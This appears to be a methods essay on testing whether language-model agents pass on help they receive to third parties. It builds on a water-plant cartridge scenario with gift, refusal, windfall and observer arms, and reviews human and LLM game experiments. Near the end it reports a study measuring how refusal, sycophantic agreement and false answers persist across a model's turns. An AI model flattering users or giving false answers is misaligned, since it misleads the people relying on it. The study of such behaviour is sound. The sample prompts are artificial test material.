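The manager of Halden is A, the model is B, the focal agent, and the manager of Corrie is C, the new recipient.

The focal agent does nothing in the first encounter. It either receives cartridges or doesn't, and it writes no reply, so a tendency to repeat its own moves can't explain how it later treats Corrie. Leng and Yuan's prompts for direct reciprocity meet this requirement, since Person A has already chosen before the model decides anything.

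Some testers will want the agent to go through the first encounter instead of reading a description of it. In that case, the software can deliver a message from Halden and change the agent's stock without asking the model for any output until the second encounter. If the system requires a confirmation of delivery, the software should write it, using the same words in every arm with a delivery.

**The new recipient does nothing in the second encounter.** If B and C played a prisoner's dilemma instead, A's kindness might lead B to expect cooperation from C, and B might cooperate because of what it expects in return. The kindness would then have changed B's forecast of C's behaviour without making B more willing to help. Corrie's manager has no decision to make, so nothing B expects from Corrie can affect what B gets. The prompt still leaves open the possibility that B takes the gift as a sign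 that plant managers in this region share their cartridges, and follows the custom.

**Nobody can reward the gift later.** The prompt says that nobody will learn what B chose and that B will not deal with either manager again. The software has to make this true by leaving B's choice out of every later prompt. The statement about future dealings covers A as well as C because B might otherwise hope to impress A by helping C. The tester should also use several pairs of names, none of which suggests that A and C belong to the same group.

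The model may miss these conditions even when the prompt states them. After recording the decision, the tester can give the same prompt to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether Halden and Corrie have the same manager, whether anyone will learn the choice, and where the extra cartridges came from. If many replies are wrong, the tester needs to rewrite the prompt before running the experiment.

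The only remaining audience is whoever reads the model's output, and the model may write to suit that reader. This effect is the same in all four arms, so it can't create a difference between them, but it can hide one if it makes the model ship cartridges nearly every time.

**Every agent holds 13 cartridges when it decides, whichever version it went through.** Chuan and Zhang matched helped players with their control group in the same way, but here the refused agent finds cartridges too, so if it gives less, the reason can't be that it has fewer. A refusal that does no lasting damage is probably a milder provocation than one that leaves B short. Refusal may therefore have a smaller effect here than in experiments where the refused player stays poor, but the effect will be easier to interpret.

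We could equalize holdings more simply by starting the refused agent with 13 cartridges and having Halden's manager refuse to give it more. But the refusal then looks reasonable, because the agent already has plenty, and it may not come across as unkind.

The passages do not mention Halden's stock. If the refusal arm said that Halden's manager still had 18 cartridges, B would have fewer than she did and might keep its own for that reason. The model could still guess that she has more after refusing than after giving, but leaving the number out makes that comparison less prominent.

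**Neither choice gives the two plants equal running time.** Before the decision, B can run for 13 days and Corrie for 9. If B ships the cartridges, B can run for 10 days and Corrie for 14. The gap is 4 days either way, so a model that acts only to reduce it has no reason to prefer one option. This matters because GPT-4 appears to favor equal splits. If shipping equalized the running times, such a model might ship in almost every run, and a gift from Halden could not raise the rate any further.

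For the same reason, the tester should run the no-event arm alone first. A giving rate between about 30% and 70% leaves room for the rate to rise or fall. If the rate is 98%, requiring the agent to give up more or making the gift less useful to Corrie may lower it. The tester should make these changes in every arm, before seeing any results from the gift arm. Otherwise the tester could keep adjusting the payoffs until a gap appears.

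### What each comparison removes

| Comparison | What is the same in both arms | What could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gift and refusal | Starting stock, gain and final stock | The gift, the refusal, or both |
| Gift and no event | Final stock | Gaining 6 cartridges, or anything connected with the gift |
| Windfall and no event | Final stock | Gaining 6 cartridges |
| Gift and windfall | Starting stock, gain and final stock | Anything connected with the gift, apart from the gain itself |
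| Refusal and windfall | Starting stock, gain and final stock | The refusal |

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the agent ships cartridges in 62% of gift runs, 55% of windfall runs, 50% of no-event runs and 40% of refusal runs. The gap between gift and refusal is 22 percentage points. Measuring both from the windfall arm divides it into two parts:

22 = (62 − 55) + (55 − 40) = 7 + 15

More than two thirds of the gap comes from the refusal. The gift arm is 12 points above the no-event arm, but 5 of those points also appear when the cartridges come from a crate, so at most 7 could be upstream reciprocity.

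The experiment relies most on the windfall arm, so the source of the windfall matters. Sun and colleagues used a computer program, which is reasonable for human subjects because they are unlikely to see a program as a benefactor. A language-model agent is itself a program and may work with other programs all day, so if "the ordering software" gave it 6 cartridges, it might treat the software as a benefactor. An unmarked crate avoids this. A company promotion or a bonus from the head office would be worse than software, since both come from people who decided to be generous.

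Without the no-event arm, a tester who found no difference between the gift and windfall arms could not tell whether both had raised giving or neither had. If both had, the agent gives more after any gain, as the people in Avalos-Trujillo's experiment may have done. If neither had, the agent may be unresponsive to anything that happened earlier in the week.

The refusal arm is worth running even if a tester cares only about kindness, because most published comparisons, including Leng and Yuan's eight-model study, are between help and refusal or harm. With this arm, the tester can show how much of such a gap comes from help and how much from refusal. A tester interested mainly in refusal could add another control in which B looks for cartridges on Tuesday morning, finds none, and discovers the crate later that day. B would fail to get a hoped-for gain in both arms, but a person would be responsible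 only in the refusal arm.

A 7-point gap between gift and windfall would still not establish reciprocity. The gift arm is the only one of the four in which somebody hands over cartridges, so B might be copying that example. The wording makes copying harder, since the gift passage describes letting B "have" 6 cartridges while the decision is whether to "ship" 3, but it doesn't rule it out. The next section adds an observer arm to control for this, in which Halden's manager gives the cartridges to another plant. The gift passage is also slightly warmer in tone than the one about the crate, so mood-like priming might contribute to the gap.

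### Letting the agent choose an amount

Leng and Yuan let their agents choose how much to give, which provides more information per run than a yes-or-no choice. The same four arms work with amounts, as long as the tester keeps what the agent holds separate from what it has just received. In Leng and Yuan's game, these were the same number.

Suppose every agent ends up with 12 cartridges. Some started with 10 and received 2, while others started with 2 and received 10. Half of each group got the extra cartridges from Halden's manager and half from the crate. An agent that gives half of what it holds will give 6 in all cases. An agent that gives half of what it just received will give 1 after receiving 2 and 5 after receiving 10, whether the cartridges came from the manager or the crate.

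An agent that responds to its benefactor will give more after a gift than after an equal windfall, and the difference may well grow with the size of the gift. If GPT-4 was only splitting its money, as seems likely, its giving would not differ between gift and crate or increase with the size of the gift. Nobody has run this version, so a giver may have affected GPT-4 in a way that Leng and Yuan's design could not detect.

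Letting agents choose how much to give makes an equal split possible again, and a model may choose it nearly every time. If almost every agent in the no-event arm gives exactly half, the yes-or-no version with two unequal outcomes is the better test.

### What happens to the record of the first encounter

In the sample prompt, the agent reads the full record of what happened on Monday and Tuesday. Many agent systems would instead shorten old material to save space, or move it to a separate memory and retrieve parts of it later. The tester has to decide before the first run whether to keep the record verbatim, summarize it, or leave it out.

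Keeping the record of the first encounter verbatim is best for a main test, because the tester then knows exactly what the agent read. But it also gives the agent the most opportunity to copy, which the label and wording controls have to address.

If the model writes its own summaries, they may differ in tone between arms far more than the original passages did. After a gift, the model might write that Halden's manager "generously shared her supplies", and after finding the crate, that "stock rose by 6". The kind words about Halden would also be the model's own, so they could influence its decision about Corrie much as an earlier move would. To test summaries, the tester should write one for each arm, match them for length and tone, and use the same wording in every run. Testing a system that writes its own summaries is also legitimate, but the result will apply to the model and its memory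 together.

If the software deletes the record in this design, the agent in every arm reads only that it has 13 cartridges and may ship 3 of them. Because the prompts are then identical, any difference between the arms must be due to chance or to a fault, such as a memory store that still contains Tuesday's message. Deleting the record in a small number of runs therefore checks the software. In a design where helped agents end up richer, deletion instead tests for a wealth effect.

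Whatever the choice, the software should save the full context the model received when it decided. Otherwise, automatic shortening can turn a verbatim test into a summary test without anyone noticing. A later section discusses changing the memory to detect copying.

### When the model knows the experiment

The model may also be recalling published experiments, and none of the four arms rules that out. If the gift arm prompts recall more often than the windfall arm, recall will produce the same gap between them that a tester would like to attribute to reciprocity. Some published experiments compare a human giver with a chance gain, so a model trained on them could reproduce that difference too.

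Leng and Yuan's approach is particularly exposed to this. They used established games and laboratory instructions to limit the effect of their own choices on the results, and the opening instructions in the eight-model version exactly follow those of a 2002 experiment by Charness and Rabin. This is good practice with human subjects, who rarely know the literature, but the familiar wording may let a language model identify the study.

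Barrie and Törnberg, whose objection to the naming-game study came up in the first section, doubt that disguising a game is enough. They expect a model to recognize the game despite superficial changes, such as replacing the options with unusual characters, because the structure stays the same. The GPT-4.1 reply they print partly supports this, since it correctly describes the set-up as a coordination game but never mentions the naming game. They consider a completely new game one solution, but there would be no human results to compare it with unless somebody collected them. They regard the problem as fundamental and intractable when researchers can't control what a model was trained on.

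That seems too pessimistic for a test of upstream reciprocity. Almost everything a model does comes from text that people wrote, so the test is still valid if a model helps after being helped because it learned from thousands of ordinary stories about kindness. The result is misleading if the model helps only because it has recognized an experiment, since it may behave differently at work. Experiments on people have a similar problem. Barrie and Törnberg themselves cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome theory predicts in coordination games.

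What the tester needs to know, then, is whether the gap depends on the model recognising a study. Three precautions help with that.

The easiest change is a new cover story. The sample prompt is about water plants and never mentions players, rounds, points or participation fees. A story close to the agent's real work, such as sharing computing time or taking over part of another agent's workload, is better still because the result is more likely to hold in actual use. Coffee queues and held doors are the worst choices because they are the standard examples of paying it forward.

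The payoffs should also be unfamiliar. Published games often use round endowments and double or triple the gift. In the sample prompt, 3 cartridges become 5 days, and no published result gives the "right" answer for 13 and 9. Changing the payoffs also changes how attractive giving is, so each new set needs its own no-event arm.

Finally, the tester can ask the model, as Barrie and Törnberg did with the naming game. For the present test the question could be:

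> Does this situation resemble any study or theory you know of? If so, name it and say what people in it usually did.

The question should go to a fresh copy of the model, given the full prompt, so that asking it can't influence any recorded decision. The second half of the question matters because recognising a game about sharing is harmless if the model can't predict how a gift is supposed to affect the result. Barrie and Törnberg had another model classify the replies, then checked the classifications by hand. Both steps are advisable here too, because a vague mention of "social exchange" is not the same as naming pay-it-forward research.

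Models tend to answer yes to a question like this, because they tend to be helpful and can often find some theory that fits. The tester should therefore ask the same question about the windfall and no-event arms, and perhaps about an everyday decision unrelated to any experiment. If the model names a study for 9 out of 10 everyday decisions, a similar figure for the gift arm is very little evidence that it recognized the experiment. A no is not conclusive either, since a study could influence a model that fails to name it. Barrie and Törnberg mention two ways of looking for recognition without asking: examining the model's internal activity for signs of a known concept, and measuring how predictable the text of the prompt is to the model. They leave open whether either would work for simulations of this kind.

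The recognition rate is most useful for comparing several cover stories. It describes how a model responds to a prompt, so sorting individual decisions into "recognised" and "not recognised" makes little sense when different copies answered the two questions. Suppose the model names pay-it-forward research in 8 of 10 replies to a story about a coffee shop and in none of 10 replies to the one about water plants. If the gap between gift and windfall is about 10 points in both stories, recall is unlikely to be the main cause. If the gap is 10 points in the coffee-shop story and close to zero in the other, recall becomes a serious candidate. However, two stories always differ in other ways, so a tester would want to see the same pattern in three or four more before relying on it.

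## Being helped compared with watching someone else be helped

Cross-partner imitation could still explain a gap between the gift and windfall arms of the water-plant test, so the observer arm controls for it. In that arm, the focal agent reads about the same helpful act as in the gift arm, but the cartridges go to another plant, and the agent finds the same number by chance.

The prompt needs two small changes. The agent's plant gets a name, Ansty, and a third plant, Tarn, joins the story. In the gift arm, the passage about the week becomes:

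> On Monday the Ansty and Tarn plants each had 7 cartridges. On Tuesday the only open road from the Halden plant led to Ansty, and Halden's manager decided to give Ansty 6 of hers. That evening 6 forgotten cartridges turned up in Tarn's storeroom.

In the observer arm:

> On Monday the Ansty and Tarn plants each had 7 cartridges. On Tuesday the only open road from the Halden plant led to Tarn, and Halden's manager decided to give Tarn 6 of hers. That evening 6 forgotten cartridges turned up in Ansty's storeroom.

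The only difference is that the two names swap places after the first sentence. In both versions, the agent has 13 cartridges and can ship 3 of them to Corrie.

Both arms give the agent the same example to imitate and the same evidence, from the gift Halden's manager makes, of how managers here behave. An agent that imitates her, relies on that evidence, or merely repeats words or numbers should therefore ship equally often in both arms. An agent that reciprocates should ship more often in the gift arm, because only there has anybody helped it.

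Without the road in the story, Halden's manager would have chosen Tarn over Ansty. The agent might then ship less because she had passed it over, which would account for part of the gap between the arms. The storeroom replaces the unmarked crate of the earlier prompts because a model that has just read about a generous manager might guess that she sent the crate too, which would turn the observer arm into a second gift arm.

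With a matching windfall arm, in which Halden's manager is away and both plants find 6 cartridges in their storerooms, the tester can divide the earlier gap in two:

gift − windfall = (gift − observer) + (observer − windfall)

Suppose the shipping rates are 62% after a gift and 55% after a windfall, as in the previous section's illustration, and 60% in the observer arm. Then 5 points of the 7-point difference between gift and windfall also appear when the agent only watches someone else be helped, and at most 2 come from being helped.

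No published study appears to have compared how a language model treats a third party after being helped with how it does so after watching someone else be helped. Leng and Yuan came closest by comparing help received with help given to someone else, but their model was deciding how to treat the helper, so it could have been rewarding the helper's good record.

### Receiving and watching in people

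Tsvetkova and Macy (2014), in *The Social Contagion of Generosity*, ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk that separated being helped from watching someone else be helped. People signed up in groups of 150 for a short paid task, which they could do only if invited. The experimenters invited some of them directly. Each participant earned $1 or $2 plus a $1 bonus, and could keep the bonus or give it up so that a randomly chosen member of the group would also be invited. The experimenters topped up the donation so that the new person had the same pay and choice.

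Participants who owed their invitation to a donor read one extra sentence saying so. The instructions were otherwise the same, and so was the money. Separately, Tsvetkova and Macy showed some participants how many donations their group had made so far, which ranged from 0 to 223, and a list of who had given to whom. The other participants saw neither the number nor the list.

The experiment had 573 participants. Tsvetkova and Macy excluded 55 who had not understood the rules, which left 518 people and 1,070 decisions. Participants gave up the bonus 68.1% of the time.

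Among participants who could not see other people's donations, those who had received a donated invitation had about seven times the odds of giving (p = 0.030). Odds are the chance of giving divided by the chance of keeping, so the chance of giving rises by less than sevenfold. For example, a person who gives 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and seven times that is 63 to 1, or about 98%. Tsvetkova and Macy describe the change in behaviour as relatively small. A second or third donated invitation did not increase giving further.

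The effect appeared only in comparisons of the same person's decisions with and without a donor. People could go from an experimenter's invitation to a donor's but never back, so the order was always the same. Adjusting for how often someone had already played helps with this problem. But only 47 of the 327 people who played more than once changed their decision, so the estimate depends on fairly few people.

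Watching others donate also had an effect. Among people the experimenters had invited, the odds of giving were about eleven times as high for those who saw up to 75 donations as for those who saw none (p = 0.043). Above 75, giving was no longer detectably different from the baseline. Tsvetkova and Macy suspect a bystander effect, in which people who see many others helping conclude that their own contribution isn't needed. The evidence that giving actually declined is mixed. The decline was not statistically significant among people without a donor, but as the number of donations shown rose, giving held up significantly better among people who had a donor.

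The study's tables also include a comparison much like the one between the gift and observer arms, since everyone could see others' donations but only some people had received one. When the number on display was 75 or lower, people who had received a donation were no more likely to give than those who hadn't. Their estimated odds of giving were about a third as high, but chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.26). The study therefore supports each effect separately, but gives little reason to expect that receiving help adds much for people who have already seen a moderate amount of it.

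A tester should therefore show the same number of helpful acts in both arms, preferably one. If the observer passage described a dozen plants getting cartridges and the gift passage described one, an agent in the observer arm might store its own cartridges because Corrie seemed sure to get some from somebody else. It would also help to state in every arm that no other plant can supply Corrie.

### Other motives, and the pull of a number

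Outside a laboratory, someone deciding whether to help a stranger may also be thinking about repayment or reputation. Melamed, Simpson and Abernathy (2020), in *The robustness of reciprocity*, tested whether upstream reciprocity persists when those other motives are present. They had 709 people make six decisions each about how many of 10 points to give to somebody, who would receive double the amount given. Across 81 combinations of conditions, the study varied whether participants learned what a stranger had given them, what the recipient had given to them or to others, and whether the recipient or an onlooker could later return the favour. The other players were simulated, and the amounts they gave were random.

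Each extra point from a stranger raised giving by 0.13 points. Participants gave 0.51 points more when the recipient could repay them, about the same increase as four extra points from a stranger would have produced. The effect of the stranger's gift remained positive alongside every other motive. It was weaker when participants could see how generous the recipient had been to other people, which is a reason to keep Corrie's history out of the prompt. Giving depended on the total that participants had received, not on how many people it came from.

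It is unclear how much of the 0.13 is reciprocity. In the experiment by Melamed and colleagues, participants saw other people get help only from the person they were about to give to. They never saw a gift between two people who had no part in the decision, so imitation may account for some of the effect. People who received more points also expected higher pay.

Even the number on the screen may have had an effect. In *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, Katuščák and Miklánek (2022) asked 191 students in Prague how much they would pay into a group project for each possible average of three numbers. When the numbers were the other members' payments, students raised their own payment by about 0.50 tokens for each extra token in the average. When the numbers were random, they still raised it by 0.32 tokens. Katuščák and Miklánek attribute this mainly to confusion about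 the game and to anchoring, in which people's decisions shift towards an irrelevant number.

Filling in an eleven-row table probably encourages people to vary their answers, so 0.32 may be too high for a single decision. Still, 0.32 is more than twice the slope that Melamed and colleagues found for a stranger's gift. The observer arm controls for anchoring as well as imitation, because the agent reads the same numbers in both passages.

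Katuščák and Miklánek also warn that generalized reciprocity is hard to separate from conformity in an anonymous laboratory, and they count any that occurred as conformity. In their experiment, strangers' earlier choices set what a student's own group paid in, so students both learned what the strangers had done and profited from it. Bardsley and Sausgruber (2005), in *Conformism and reciprocity in public good provision*, had already separated the two by showing participants the contributions of a second group, which could not affect the participants' pay. Participants still gave more when that group gave more, and conformity accounted for about a third of the combined effect of conformity and reciprocity.

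Katuščák and Miklánek think a third is too low. Members of a participant's own group had seen the second group's contributions before choosing, so if they chose differently, the participant might assume they had a good reason and follow them instead. Their example would then be more persuasive than the second group's, and some conformity would be counted as reciprocity. The Ansty and Tarn passages avoid this problem because the same manager does the same thing, with the same knowledge, in both.

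### Copying the giver or learning the custom

If the agent ships more often in the observer arm than in the windfall arm, it may be imitating Halden's manager, or it may have concluded that managers in this region share. The observer arm doesn't separate these explanations, because the gift the agent sees is both an example to copy and evidence of how managers in the region behave.

Stating the group's giving rate in every arm makes the evidence nearly worthless while leaving the example in place. The added sentence could be:

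> Over the past few years, managers in this region who could spare cartridges shared them in 200 cases out of 400.

To see how much this changes, take an observer who starts by treating every possible giving rate as equally likely. After seeing k gifts in n cases, the observer's estimate of the rate is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

With no cases, the estimate is 1/2, and one gift from Halden raises it to 2/3. After 200 gifts in 400 cases, one more gift raises the estimate only from 50.0% to 50.1%. An agent that was only learning the custom should then ship about as often in the observer arm as in the windfall arm, but an agent that imitates should still ship more often after reading about Halden's gift.

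Models may not update their estimates this neatly, but the tester can check by showing fresh copies of the model the observer and windfall prompts and asking how often managers in the region share. If the estimates agree, a difference in shipping is unlikely to come from beliefs about the custom. Stating the rate may also raise or lower giving in every arm, so the tester needs to run another trial of the no-event arm with the rate included.

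The other approach is to describe the helpful act as unusual:

> Managers in this region almost never share cartridges, and they regard Halden's manager as an oddity.

The sentence again goes into every arm. It gives an agent that follows custom a reason to store its cartridges whichever passage it reads. An agent that imitates should still ship them more often in the observer arm than in the windfall arm.

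This version is harder to interpret. An agent that copies ordinary managers might not copy an oddity, so finding no difference wouldn't rule out imitation. A gift also looks more generous where nobody else gives, which could strengthen reciprocity in the gift arm. The stated rate is better for the main test, and the oddity is useful as a second check.

A tester can sharpen the contrast by using an example that goes against the custom. Suppose managers shared in 380 of 400 cases, but Halden's manager refuses to let Tarn have any cartridges. An agent that follows the custom should ship, while one that imitates Halden's manager should store.

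### Kindness that moves the onlooker

Watching someone do a kind thing can make people want to be kind without copying what they saw, which is an objection to calling any of this imitation. Psychologists call the feeling moral elevation, and *Moral elevation and prosocial behavior in college students* notes that it can arise when somebody else gets the benefit. For example, a person who sees a stranger pay for a child's lunch might later phone a lonely relative.

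The equivalent in a model would be text about a generous act making many kinds of generous output more likely, which would be a form of mood-like priming. Like imitation, it would raise shipping in the observer arm, and stating the group's giving rate wouldn't remove this effect.

Changing the kind of help can help distinguish copying from a general inclination to help. Suppose Halden's manager still gives cartridges, but the agent must decide whether to lend Corrie a mechanic for a day. An agent that copies the particular act has no cartridges to give, while one with a general inclination to help can still lend the mechanic. If the difference between the observer and windfall arms persists after this change, close copying is an unlikely explanation. Looser imitation, such as "do something helpful", remains possible, and it's not clear that imitation this general differs from elevation.

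The objection is less serious for the comparison between the gift and observer arms. The agent reads about the same kindness in both, so if it ships more after receiving the cartridges itself, something about receiving them must matter. But equal rates are weaker evidence against reciprocity than they seem, because watching kindness may be more moving than receiving it.

There is some evidence that watching someone else be helped makes people more helpful than being helped themselves. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial modeling*, combined 88 studies with 25,354 participants and found that seeing someone help had a moderate effect on helping, a little under half a standard deviation. The effect was larger when other people benefited from the model's act than when the participants themselves did. This compares different studies, which will have varied in many other ways. Still,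 if onlookers do respond more than beneficiaries, subtracting the observer arm's effect from the gift arm's removes too much and could hide real reciprocity.

The table gives the prediction for an agent with only one of these tendencies. A real agent could have several.

| Tendency | Gift compared with observer | Observer compared with windfall | Observer compared with windfall, giving rate stated |
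|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | More giving after the gift | Same | Same |
| Imitating the giver | Same | More giving after watching | More giving after watching |
| Learning the custom | Same | More giving after watching | Same |
| General response to kindness | Same, or less after the gift | More giving after watching | More giving after watching |

### How the arm goes wrong in a language model

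The gift and observer passages are easier to compare if Tarn finds 6 cartridges whenever Ansty gets the gift, because both passages then describe the same two events. Making the observer passage by changing "you" to "the Tarn plant" in the earlier gift passage, and adding a sentence in which the agent finds 6 cartridges, would give it 35 words to the gift passage's 22. It would also mention two arrivals of cartridges instead of one and have an extra sentence between Halden's gift and the decision. Any of these differences could affect what the model writes. Padding the gift passage with weather would equalise the length but leave the other differences.

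The order of the events still needs to be balanced. In the passages above, just before the agent reads about its stock, it reads about Tarn in the gift arm and about its own plant in the observer arm. In half of the runs of each arm, the storeroom find should therefore come before Halden's gift.

"Let you have 6" and "let Tarn have 6" differ in who benefits, which is what the test is about, but also in whether they use the word "you". The instructions address the model as "you" too, so it may give more weight to sentences containing that word. Naming the agent's plant puts both gifts in the third person, but the model then has to keep track of which plant it manages. If it fails to, it can't distinguish the gift arm from the observer arm, and the gap between them shrinks towards zero. The comprehension questions for a fresh copy should therefore include one about which plant it manages. A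 tester can also run a second-person version to see whether the gap is much larger there.

The last danger is that the agent identifies with Tarn. If the prompt says that the two plants have the same owner, or that another copy of the same model manages Tarn, the agent may treat help to Tarn as help to its own side. Reciprocity would then raise giving in the observer arm too, and comparing the arms would not reveal it.

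An instruction to imagine how Tarn's manager feels could do the same. Researchers sometimes add similar instructions on purpose. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* tested a plain prompt and, separately, a version that also asked the model to consider what it would have done in the donor's place. Servátka (2007), in *Separating Reputation, Social Influence, and Identification Effects in a Dictator Game*, also treated identification as a distinct influence, and found that identification and social influence affected people's giving less than reputation did. To test whether identification affects a model's behavior, an experimenter can compare runs in which a stranger manages Tarn with runs in which a copy of the agent does.

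## Checking whether the agent repeats earlier moves or words

An agent that gives after reading about a gift may only be copying its earlier partner's action, or the words used to describe it, or repeating its own earlier move. In the water-plant test, the agent is passive in the first encounter, so it has no move of its own to repeat. But in most published games both players move, and an agent at work will usually have done something in its earlier exchanges. A tester then has to separate copying the partner from repeating its own move before asking whether either explains how the agent treats somebody new.

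### The agent's own move and its partner's

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each against a copy of itself. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, listed all earlier moves and the penalty for each outcome, and told the agent to keep its total penalty low. Two agents played ten rounds in each of 10,000 games, making 200,000 decisions in total.

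After the first round, every decision follows one of four pairs of moves: CC, CD, DC or DD. Here C means cooperate, not the new recipient, and D means defect. The agent's own move comes first, so pCD is how often the agent cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected.

To find the effect of the partner's move, we hold the agent's own move fixed. If the agent cooperated last time, the partner's cooperation changes its rate by pCC − pCD. If the agent defected, the change is pDC − pDD. The partner effect is the average of the two:

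partner effect = [(pCC − pCD) + (pDC − pDD)] / 2

Holding the partner's move fixed gives the effect of the agent's own move in the same way:

own-move effect = [(pCC − pDC) + (pCD − pDD)] / 2

The interaction measures whether the partner's move matters more after the agent has cooperated than after it has defected:

interaction = [(pCC − pCD) − (pDC − pDD)] / 2

Suppose an agent cooperates at rates of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 after CC, CD, DC and DD. The partner's cooperation raises the rate from 0.6 to 0.9 if the agent cooperated and from 0.1 to 0.4 if the agent defected, so the partner effect is 0.3. The agent's own cooperation raises the rate from 0.4 to 0.9 if the partner cooperated and from 0.1 to 0.6 if the partner defected, so the own-move effect is 0.5. The interaction is zero because the partner's move makes the same difference whether the agent cooperated or defected.

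A tit-for-tat agent, which always copies its partner's last move, has a partner effect of 1 and scores zero on the other two measures. An agent that always repeats its own last move has an own-move effect of 1. A win-stay, lose-shift agent, which keeps its move after its partner cooperates and switches after its partner defects, has an interaction of 1.

Han and colleagues found these values:

| Model | Partner effect | Own-move effect | Interaction |
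|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.243 | 0.288 | 0.172 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.141 | 0.277 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.169 | 0.573 | 0.020 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.189 | 0.690 | 0.007 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.095 | 0.749 | −0.085 |

In all five models, the agent's own last move weighed more than its partner's. The difference was small for Claude and very large for Qwen, which cooperated slightly less after its partner had cooperated.

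Han and colleagues warn against a shortcut that they say other researchers often use to measure reciprocity, the difference pCD − pDC. It looks sensible, because the partner has defected in the first case and cooperated in the second, so a reciprocator should produce a negative number. But the agent's own move differs between the two cases as well. Subtracting the formulas above shows what the shortcut measures:

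pCD − pDC = own-move effect − partner effect

For the agent in the example, the result is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A tester would conclude that this agent punishes cooperation, although its partner's cooperation raises the agent's cooperation rate by 0.3 whichever move the agent itself made. All five models in the table would fail in the same way, including the four with a positive partner effect.

The own-move effects also need caution, because the analysis appears to pool agents whose prompts said they were cooperative with agents whose prompts said they were selfish. If half the agents cooperated 80% of the time and half 10%, regardless of earlier moves, an agent that had just cooperated would probably belong to the first half, so it would probably cooperate again. The own-move effect would be about 0.5 even though no agent's earlier moves influenced its later ones.

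This matters most for Qwen, which cooperated more when told it was selfish, by 68 percentage points at most payoff levels and by 91 at the lowest. That line could account for much of Qwen's own-move effect. GPT-5.4 Nano is a better case for genuine persistence, because the line made almost no difference to it at most payoff levels. Han and colleagues report these numbers descriptively and don't claim that one move caused the next.

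A tester can avoid the problem by writing the earlier moves into the record instead of waiting for the agent to make them. If the software randomly assigns each of the four pairs to a quarter of the runs, the four groups of agents are otherwise alike, and the formulas measure what each move causes. But some records will contain moves the model would rarely have chosen, and it may respond oddly to them. The tester can check for this by comparing these runs with others in which the agent made the same move itself.

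Even a partner effect measured in this way doesn't establish reciprocity. An agent that simply copies its partner's last choice makes the same moves as one playing tit-for-tat, the textbook reciprocal strategy. In Han's prompts, Option B meant cooperation in every round, so repaying a partner looks the same as copying a letter.

### From one partner to another

Another weakness of the "reciprocity index" from the first section is that it ignores the agent's own last move. It only compares the agent's cooperation after its partner cooperates with its cooperation after its partner defects. Of the 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, only LLaMA 3.3 70B has a negative index, at −7.9 points.

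To see how ignoring the agent's own move can inflate the index, take the agent from the worked example again. In a long game, partners tend to settle into the same move, so suppose that 40% of rounds are CC, 40% are DD, and CD and DC make up 10% each. After the partner cooperates, the agent cooperates at a rate of

(0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.8

After the partner defects, the rate is 0.2, so the index is 60 points. This is twice the partner effect of 30 because a cooperating partner has usually been facing an agent that was already cooperating. That may partly explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 has an index of 63.4 and a partner effect of only about 24 points, though the two figures also come from studies with different games and opponents.

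The same 25-model study shows that repetition does not fully explain the models' play. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of ninth rounds but never in the tenth, which was the last. An agent that only repeated its own move, or only copied its partner's, would have kept cooperating in many of those games. The study also drew new letters for the options at the start of each game. This prevents a preference for one letter from biasing the totals, but the letters stay the same within a game, so an agent can still match its partner's last move by copying the letter.

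Neither dataset can show upstream reciprocity, because the agent has a single partner for the whole game and its responses to that partner are at most direct reciprocity. To study transfer, the tester needs the same four pairs of moves from the first encounter, but must measure whether the agent then helps a new recipient. The partner effect is then how much Halden's move changes the agent's likelihood of helping Corrie, the new recipient, with the agent's own move towards Halden held fixed. In a two-sided game the partner's move also changes what the agent earns, so the software has to equalise holdings before the second encounter.

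A network experiment comes somewhat closer to a change of partner. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) placed language-model agents in the positions people had held in an earlier prisoner's dilemma on a network. Each round, every agent read its neighbours' moves from the previous round and then chose a single move to play against all its current neighbours. In one condition the neighbours stayed the same. In another, the software reshuffled them every round, so agents read one group's moves and then chose how to treat another.

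Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared nine models and picked the Llama 4 model because its average cooperation was closest to people's. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's had, but its decisions followed different rules. The researchers split the choices by the agent's own last move and by the share of neighbours who had cooperated. Agents with fixed neighbours on a regular grid typically differed from people by about 40 percentage points after cooperating and 24 after defecting. After defecting, they also responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite way to people.

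With reshuffled neighbours on the grid, the agent typically differed from people by about 5 points after it had defected and still by 34 after it had cooperated. So the agent's own last move changed how closely it resembled people even when its neighbours were new. The experiment does not isolate reciprocity towards newcomers, because an agent whose neighbours have just cooperated has also earned more, seen an example to imitate and gained a reason to expect cooperation from the next group. It does show that a tester can't assume a model combines its own last move with other players' moves as people do.

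### Evidence that earlier text carries over

Persistence also occurs outside games. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, looked at three behaviours in conversation: refusing a request, agreeing with the user to please them, and giving a false answer. They had three open models answer strings of questions and recorded whether the behaviour appeared in each answer. Their measure adds the chance that a behaviour continues once it has appeared to the chance that it stays away once it is absent:

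trace = P(present | present) + P(absent | absent)

A trace of 1 means that the last answer doesn't help predict the next one. Since P(absent | absent) is 1 − P(present | absent), subtracting 1 from the trace leaves P(present | present) − P(present | absent). This difference is the effect of the agent's own last move in a setting where no partner moves. The average trace was 1.31, so on average a behaviour was 31 percentage points more likely after an answer that contained it than after one that didn't. Refusal persisted most, at 57 to 59 points, and false answers least, at 12 to 13.

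Some of this persistence may come from the questions. Simhi and colleagues ordered them so that each resembled the one before, and a model that refuses one dangerous request would probably refuse a similar one even if it had not seen the first. When they shuffled the questions, the carry-over weakened. That could mean that earlier text has less influence after a change of topic, or that neighbouring questions no longer called for the same response. Asking each question alone, with no history, gives the baseline needed to tell these explanations apart.

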